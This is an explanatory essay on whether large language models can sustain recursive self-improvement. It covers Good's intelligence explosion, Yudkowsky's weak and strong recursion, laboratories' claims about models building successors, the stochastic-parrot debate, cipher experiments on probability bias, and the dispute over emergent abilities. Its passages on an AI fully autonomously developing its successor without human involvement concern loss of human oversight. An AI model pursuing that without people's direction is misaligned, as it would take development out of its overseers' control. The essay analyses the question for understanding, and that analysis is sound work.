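# Reasoning in large language models and recursive self-improvement

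## The question and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea dates from the 1960s, but the current debate is about large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers now use these models to write much of the code for the next ones, and some say the models could eventually do the rest of the work.

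Other people think that a language model cannot drive recursive self-improvement, because that process depends on finding something new and the model only produces probable continuations of text, or only associates one thing with another as animals do. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of how developers make these models. It also takes care with the word "self-improvement", because the two sides often use it for different processes.

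### Making and using a language model

Software first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed list of usually tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each entry on the list comes next. To produce text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

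What the network computes depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text. At each position, a training program takes the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually follows and computes a penalty of −log p. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever it knows of grammar or chemistry because that knowledge helps it predict the next token, not because developers program it in.

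After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human ratings, from another model that imitates those ratings, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning does not require text for the model to match, so "trained to predict text" describes pretraining much better than what comes after.

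Models also do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can use results from earlier steps in later ones.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command based on that output. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running it and reading the results, so agents matter for self-improvement in a way that chatbots do not. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and what it learns during a task is kept in its input or in files. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after training has ended.

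### From Good's argument to the phrase

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, a page on the reference site History of Information, credits his paper with that concept.

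Good's definition describes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it follows that such a machine would also surpass them at designing machines. The step from better machines to an explosion is weaker, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good's argument also does not cover a machine that is better than people at some parts of the design work and worse at others, which is roughly the situation in 2026. He was aware of such a division of labour in his own day, and wrote that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people had it in imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

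The phrase "recursive self-improvement" goes back at least to 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He was thinking of a "seed AI", a program with access to its own code and enough intelligence to rewrite it. To explain what would be new about it, he divided every process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. Evolution worked on the genes of early humans, and human brains work on human culture. In both cases the content grew faster and faster while the improver stayed much the same, and Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, better content makes the improver more intelligent.

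He also expected a long intermediate period. At one stage he described, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the programmers' work, but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. He did not think a feeble system could make itself intelligent this way. In his view, strong self-improvement would follow from building an intelligent core and was not an easy substitute for building one, a claim that present-day sceptics could accept.

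Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* expresses the difference mathematically. If someone with a steady salary buys one bond and spends the interest every year, their income is slightly higher but still constant, so their cumulative earnings y follow dy/dt = A and grow linearly. If they keep reinvesting the interest, then dy/dt = Ay, and their earnings grow exponentially. One can tell the two cases apart by giving the person $10,000 and seeing whether their earning rate rises permanently.

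He applied the same test to computer chips. A reader had said that the chip industry was already recursive because its engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving the engineers computers from ten years in the future would hardly speed them up, since computing power was not what limited their work. The result would be different if, unrealistically, the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. If chip speed first doubled after eighteen months, the next doubling would take nine months of calendar time, the one after that four and a half, and the whole infinite series would add up to only thirty-six months. The equation would then be dy/dt = e^y, whose solution y = −ln(C − t) goes to infinity at the finite time C. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then.

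One commenter thought the guess about chip engineers was plainly wrong, because nobody could simulate a modern chip on old hardware. Another pointed out that a loop of factors that reinforce each other need not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed with the second point and added that the recursive version is slower than the non-recursive one if returns are poor enough.

### What the phrase means now

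*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the recent surge of interest to a report that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published in June 2026. By then the phrase covered several different things. Some leading AI companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to an Associated Press report that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

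In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI assists human researchers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that this has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

In a more demanding sense, AI leads whole tasks while people supervise. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced the same month also fits this sense. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

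Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable.

People can easily switch between these senses without noticing. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", then explained that the process was not yet fully automated. Jack Clark of Anthropic used nearly the same words to describe something that has not happened. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes him as saying that each new Claude could one day come from the version before it "without human involvement", whereas people are still involved in the process Musk described.

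Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, proposed a simpler division in 2026 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with human beings, because people pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them. He considers the companies' published figures and a study that found faster progress at Anthropic to be ample evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. When a model completes a well-specified task, he suspects that it is mostly people who are "doing the specifying".

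Assisted research and supervised research are both what Ball calls weak recursion. He expects that even weak recursion could bring faster gains in capability than any so far.

Ball's terms resemble Yudkowsky's, but his distinction depends on whether anyone other than the system is in charge, while Yudkowsky's depends on whether the improver gets better. If people in a laboratory set every goal while each new model does more of the research and does it better, Ball would call that weak recursion. By Yudkowsky's test, it has at least begun to be strong, because the laboratory and its models together form an improver that is getting better. Showing that people still set the goals therefore rules out self-improvement in the strict sense, but does not show that the feedback is small.

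### The sceptical argument

The case against language models comes in many versions, most of which fit one pattern:

1. To sustain recursive self-improvement, a system needs capability X.
2. Large language models lack X.
3. Therefore large language models cannot sustain recursive self-improvement.

The argument's form is valid, so if X means the same thing in both premises, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But if "understanding" means conscious grasp in premise 2 and the competent use of concepts in premise 1, both premises may be true without supporting the conclusion. The meaning of "self-improvement" matters too. A system that builds its successor alone may need X, while a model that works in a human team can do without it because its colleagues supply it. Sometimes X can also come from a verifier, which is anything that checks a candidate answer, such as a proof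 checker, a test suite, an experiment or another model. Premise 2 describes today's models, so a conclusion about what language models *cannot* do also needs a reason why further training of the same kind would not provide X.

The oldest candidate for X is understanding, the claim being that a model arranges words without understanding what they mean. Some critics also say that models cannot reason beyond their training data, in which case a loop built on them would stall once it had used up the ideas people had already written down. Others say the missing ability is learning from experience, since a human researcher carries the lessons of one project into the next, while a model with fixed weights can do so only through notes. Self-checking is another candidate, because a model that cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones might pass its errors on to its successor. People in this dispute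 use "animal-like" in two opposite ways. Some mean mere association, which they rank below human thought, and others mean the learning from experience that language models have yet to match.

The last candidate is research judgement, which means choosing the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Anthropic concedes to the sceptics that large gaps persist in Claude's ability to choose goals, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods and architectures could close them. But it argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that if Claude does nearly all of that, each researcher can steer far more work, even if Claude never acquires good judgement. This is a reasonable answer to premise 1 for research under human direction, but not for the strict sense, in which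 no human steers. Anthropic also has a product to sell, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw in the report both "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

Some doubts do not fit the pattern. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to bottlenecks in data and computing power, which could hold back recursive self-improvement no matter how capable the models became.

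### Understanding, reasoning and improving AI

Much of the dispute confuses three questions: whether a language model understands anything, whether it reasons reliably, and whether it can improve AI. Answering the first does not settle the third, though people often assume it does. A good example is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

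If a philosopher proved that Claude understands nothing, the code would still run 52 times faster and pass its checks, and anyone training a small model with it would still save time. Nor does understanding imply the ability to speed up a training program, since many people understand what they read but could not do this.

Reliable reasoning is not strictly necessary here either. If nine of an agent's ten ideas are bad, timing the code and checking its correctness will rule them out, wasting only some computing time. But people chose this task and fixed the measure of success in advance. Anthropic itself warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should read it as a gain in real training runs. A laboratory deciding which experiment to run next month has no such quick test. A bad choice may waste weeks before anyone notices, so the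 quality of the model's reasoning matters far more.

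## What predicting the next word can teach a model

The claim that a language model only produces probable continuations starts from a true description of pretraining. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the penalty of −log p that the training program charges for each token is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, the bar means "given", and log is the natural logarithm. This average is called the loss, and pretraining has no other aim than to lower it.

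Take the sentence "The glass fell and broke", count each word as one token, and suppose that a network gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| glass | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| fell | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| and | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| broke | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The negative logarithms of the five words' probabilities add up to 15.02, so the loss, which is their average, is about 3.0. A network that gave each word a probability of one in twenty would have about the same loss. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.0000003, whose negative logarithm is also 15.02. Lowering the loss therefore raises the probability the network assigns to the whole training text. The formula isn't specific to language, and *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to chess, treating each move as a token and a complete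 game as a sentence.

Suppose that a second network gives "broke" a probability of 0.6. Its loss on that word is 0.69 lower. The network may have learned that "fell and broke" is a common phrase in its training text, or it may have some internal representation of glass as brittle. The loss is the same either way, because it depends only on the probability and not on how the network computes it. The two computations would give different predictions only on other sentences, such as one in which a steel cup falls, and training can favour one over the other only if such sentences occur in the training text.

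### The octopus and the parrot

Some linguists think that no computation learned in this way could amount to understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention concerns something outside language, and understanding an expression means recovering it. A system trained only to predict strings is given the expressions but not the intentions, so they argue that it cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it gets.

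Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to send that when A wrote about ropes and nails, and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!"

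The argument depends on the premise that text alone does not contain enough information to recover what the text is about. That premise does not follow from the definition of meaning, since people often infer things they have never observed from the traces those things leave. Bender and Koller support it partly with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. They also cite research on children, including the finding that Dutch-speaking children who watch German television do not pick up German from it. This research is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a very different learner could extract from trillions of tokens.

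Bender and Koller also predict how the octopus will behave, which matters more for self-improvement than whether it understands anything. They write that its use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words refer to. However, they do not apply this prediction to every task. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. If such programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who responds to every success this way can keep denying that models understand, but can no longer use that denial to predict what models will be unable to do.

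Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which was mainly a warning about the costs and harms of ever larger models. In her lecture slides, Bender defines a stochastic parrot as a system "for haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data without any reference to meaning. The parrot argument keeps the octopus premise and adds that readers supply the coherence themselves. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that English speakers "take it in and apply meaning to it", and so are easily fooled.

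This is a fair warning about judging a model by how well it chats. It applies less well to code, because a program can't compile or pass its tests just because a reader guessed charitably at what it meant. The word "haphazardly" also claims more than the octopus argument supports, because the octopus predicts B's replies with great accuracy and can notice that words like "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar contexts.

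The dispute has continued through several generations of models. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as still saying in 2025 that models "only manipulate the form of language". The paper itself calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write.

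### What text can reveal about its causes

One reply, based on data compression, is that very good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the text. An encoder that uses the network's probabilities can store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives the whole text. The sentence about the glass would take about 22 bits, compared with 192 bits at eight bits per character. A network with a lower loss is therefore a better compressor, and the best way to compress a large body of data is often to find the rule that generated it.

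There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain or any network could memorise. The rule for adding digits and carrying is short, and a network that has learned it can predict sums it has never seen. Text about falling glasses or court cases also depends on underlying causes, and a network that represents some of them should predict the text better. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that abstractions may emerge as "useful compressions for solving statistical prediction problems".

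Training a model to predict the next word encourages it to learn the facts and rules behind the text, but does not force it to. Learning a rule lowers the loss only where the rule improves predictions, and ten-digit sums are so rare in ordinary text that a model could get all of them wrong with almost no increase in its loss. A shallow pattern that works most of the time may also be easier to learn. Training makes small adjustments that lower the loss, and does not search for the shortest description of the data. Researchers therefore have to look inside a model, or test it on unfamiliar cases, to find out how much it has learned of what lies behind the text.

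Others think that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, and that meaning need not connect words to something outside language. This is plausible for "prime number", which people define through other mathematical terms, but much less plausible for "coconut". Bender and Koller accept that networks capture similarity of meaning, but consider this a weak reflection of meaning itself and not enough to build a catapult. They are probably right about the catapult, but improving AI consists largely of mathematics and software, where relations between symbols make up much more of the subject.

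The simplest reply to the octopus argument is that it does not cover the models now in use. Bender and Koller restricted it to systems trained only on predicting strings, and they allowed that other kinds of data could teach meaning. Developers now also train many models on images and the results of using tools, and with rewards. One of Bender and Koller's examples shows how much the training data matters. They imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then asked what a given program will print. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which such a model never sees. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from those tests,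 provided that its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

An agent that writes code, runs it and receives a score for passing tests gets such input-output pairs all the time. By the paper's definition, current training therefore supplies the missing information for programming, even if a model's information about coconuts is still second-hand.

### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

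Even if prediction can teach a model more than surface patterns, it may also leave the model with a habit of favoring probable text. The best-known evidence comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is probable as text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

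One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every output except the correct one, so the second should not matter. But a network's estimates are never perfect. Suppose a network estimates that the coded letters are twenty times more likely if the hidden word is "chanted" than if it is "changed", but that "changed" is a hundred times more likely at that point in the sentence. It will then rate "changed" five times more likely overall. GPT-4 made this mistake in a sentence about names "chanted for security reasons". McCoy and colleagues analyze the problem a model has to solve, and do not claim that a network actually computes these two factors.

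To test the idea, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by using software to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then made a very improbable set by shuffling all but the first and last words of those altered sentences ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They encoded each sentence by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet and asked the models to decode it. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time on the ordinary sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. In the same comparison, its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53%.

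How common the task was also mattered. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), compared all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the internet, and fewer than 3% for every other shift, although the procedure is the same. With a shift of 10, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy instead of a sentence about a university professor. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting alphabetically and 32% when sorting in reverse. Sorting numbers served as a control because ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

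These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, which mostly had to answer without writing out any steps. Even then, Claude 3 was a partial exception to the pattern, since it handled some rare shifts well but still did best at 13. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do them. Hardly any text contains a sentence like the one about the jungle of dogs, so a system that only reproduced likely text would never decode it. GPT-4 sometimes decoded such sentences, which is evidence against the word "only" in "only probable continuations", but its high failure rate shows that familiar text still strongly influenced its answers.

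The same group then tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It did nearly as well on the hardest sentences as GPT-4 had done on the easiest. It also had much less trouble than GPT-4 with rare versions of tasks. When the task was to join the second letters of a list of words instead of the first, GPT-4 scored 3% and o1-preview scored 99.9%. However, some of the effect of rarity returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote more tokens before giving improbable answers, even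 when it got them right.

Later evidence is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decoding problems, found that no model did well on every cipher. One wrong answer it records contained the address "123 Main St" and the telephone number 555-1234, a stock example much like GPT-4's Shakespeare. But the benchmark was not designed to measure the effect of an answer's probability.

Zimmerman and colleagues more deliberately tested instructions that conflict with familiar text. In one experiment, published in September 2026 but using older models such as GPT-4o, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. One version asked for an ordinary English story. Another described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In the typical GPT-4o output, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English story and 57% in the invented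 language. Both prompts contained the same list, so seeing the pairs cannot by itself explain this difference. But every model used somewhat more rare pairs after seeing the list, even when asked for ordinary English.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong parrot hypothesis fails even for models with only pretraining, but their evidence is mixed. They tested one such model, a version of Llama. It produced the unusual double verbs that another task required, but in the story task its use of the rare pairs did not differ reliably between the two prompts. The evidence is much stronger for models with further training.

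### Probable by what standard?

After pretraining, a continuation is probable if it resembles what people would have written next. After reinforcement learning, it may instead be probable because similar answers scored well, whether or not anyone would have written them. The model still produces probable continuations, but they are probable according to the probabilities the trained model assigns. This doesn't mean its answers are poor, just as choosing moves at random from a list weighted towards strong ones doesn't mean a chess program plays badly.

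A sceptic could make the more substantial claim that reward only raises the probability of answers that the pretrained model could already give. Some evidence from small models supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems on which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Sampling the earlier model 64 times on each problem indicated that training had mainly raised the probability of solutions that model could already produce. But in a separate run, longer training modestly improved reasoning.

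But making existing steps more likely can greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It will finish the whole task correctly about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per step, it will do so about 61% of the time. That improvement could make people willing to give the model long projects, even though it could already take every step.

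A reward can also depend on the model's whole answer rather than on one token at a time. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) suggests that this favours strategies that stay coherent over many steps, which next-token prediction does not reward. In a small experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), networks trained with prediction followed by reinforcement learning were better than those trained with prediction alone at determining whether a string of 50 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones.

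Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. The article's author remains unsure how to interpret what such models are doing, but the solution was a probable enough continuation for the model to produce it. Producing only probable continuations therefore does not rule out finding something new.

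The cipher experiments support a narrower worry that, if models still lean towards what people would normally write, they should be least reliable when the truth is surprising, such as when an experiment contradicts the published literature. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run Python code, and a few lines of it can decode a shuffled sentence as easily as an ordinary one. Writing a program to tell whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug is harder. It is unclear how large the bias still is in 2026 models, because the group's published tests stop at o1-preview.

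## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Sceptics who say that language models lack some ability rely on evidence from existing models, and its implications for the next models depend on how abilities develop. If abilities improve steadily with size, researchers can extrapolate from small models to larger ones. If abilities appear without warning, the failure of every current model at a task is weak evidence about the next model, though it is no reason to expect success either.

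### The 2022 definition and two of its curves

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. They collected results from earlier papers and compared models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a typical emergent ability, scores stay near the level of random guessing while compute grows many times over, and then rise well above that level.

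One of their curves shows scores on an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores for three-digit addition alone of 1% for a model with six billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The gap between the last two sizes is too large to tell whether scores jumped suddenly or rose steeply.

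Another curve shows results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or its training to predict the next token, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general kind as GPT-3, and it beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. So in at least one case, experts suspected next-token prediction of causing a failure that more of the same training fixed.

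Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which no model beat chance, many of them involving abstract reasoning such as chess or hard mathematics, and warned that some abilities might never emerge. Models have since become able to do hard mathematics, but only those that also had reinforcement learning and a chain of thought. Factors other than size already mattered in 2022. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

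### Scaling laws

The jumps were surprising because the loss, the average penalty in pretraining, falls very regularly as models grow. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. For a fixed amount of training text, one common form is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of weights, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes. Suppose that α is 0.1. Making the model ten times larger then multiplies the second term by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, whatever size it started from. Similar curves for compute hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can estimate the loss of an expensive model before training it. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in a rare skill such as three-digit addition may not show up in the curve.

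### The objection that the jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. They assume that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability of getting that token right, so p equals e^(−loss) and must rise smoothly too. But many tests use exact match, which gives one point if the whole answer is right and nothing otherwise. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, it scores a point with probability p⁵.

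| Probability of each token | Average number of right tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of correct tokens less than doubles, but the exact-match score rises from 3% to 59%. At p = 0.2, a model would almost certainly score zero on a hundred-question test and would seem to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

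Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. A model gets full marks on a question if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Raising that probability from 0.24 to 0.26 may be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and if this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the score rises sharply.

They tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had to match exactly, accuracy on the longer ones showed the familiar jump as models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exactly correct answers more often than chance would predict.

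Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Only four of its 39 preferred metrics had produced any of the jumps on a hand-made list of emergent abilities, and two of the four, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of those jumps. They argue that this isn't just because many tests use those two metrics, since BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and a real jump in ability should also have appeared under the other metrics.

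The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. Small networks that reconstruct photographs improved steadily with size when the researchers measured the average error. When they instead counted how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly.

The experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had earlier warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was falling while scores were still near chance. They thought exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because many occurred on classification tasks, which do not require a long answer to match exactly.

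### What remains with finer measurements

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the mirage paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence for their view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their scores on twelve tests with their pretraining loss. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to rise.

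To rule out the mirage explanation, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option on the exam questions, which began to rise at the same loss. They then used the Brier score, one of the continuous metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. In the experiment, the Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but it was no better than what a model would get by giving every option 25%.

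Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This explains why a smaller model with more or better training can overtake a larger one. However, the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and training text, and they do not promise further thresholds at lower losses.

Their curves have a corner at 2.2, after which scores climb gradually. Distinguishing a sudden start from a sudden rise clarifies much of the dispute. The mirage argument is strongest against sudden rises. Du and colleagues' results are good evidence that some abilities start suddenly, but do not suggest that a model goes from very poor to expert performance in one step.

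Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is in-context learning, the ability to use examples given in the prompt. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise it, larger models become predictably better at this, and additional training also makes them better at following instructions. Apparently separate jumps in arithmetic and history could then have a common cause. Answer formats may also matter, because a model that knows some history scores zero on a multiple-choice exam if it does not reply with one of the permitted letters. These explanations make the individual jumps less mysterious, but learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples is itself a general ability that is useful for research.

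### Luck and prediction

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, examined how much results depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 small networks to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The most common result changed abruptly at a certain size, while the proportion of successful networks rose much more gradually. By choosing different seeds, the researchers could get either a smooth curve or a jump from the same data and settings.

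The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of the worst error in each answer. They also found a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs suddenly began to appear, but networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore greatly overestimate how large a network has to be to succeed.

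They found something similar in a real language model, the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, randomly reset the last layers of each, and retrained them on news articles mixed with some exam questions. Some copies scored near 0% on the exam because they did not answer in the required format, while others reached or exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 copies of a version three times as large did about as well as guessing or better.

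A laboratory usually trains its largest model only once, so if these results apply at that scale, a missing ability may partly be due to chance. Nobody can afford to train such a model 80 times to find out. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also points to real discontinuities, though again only in small models. It reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

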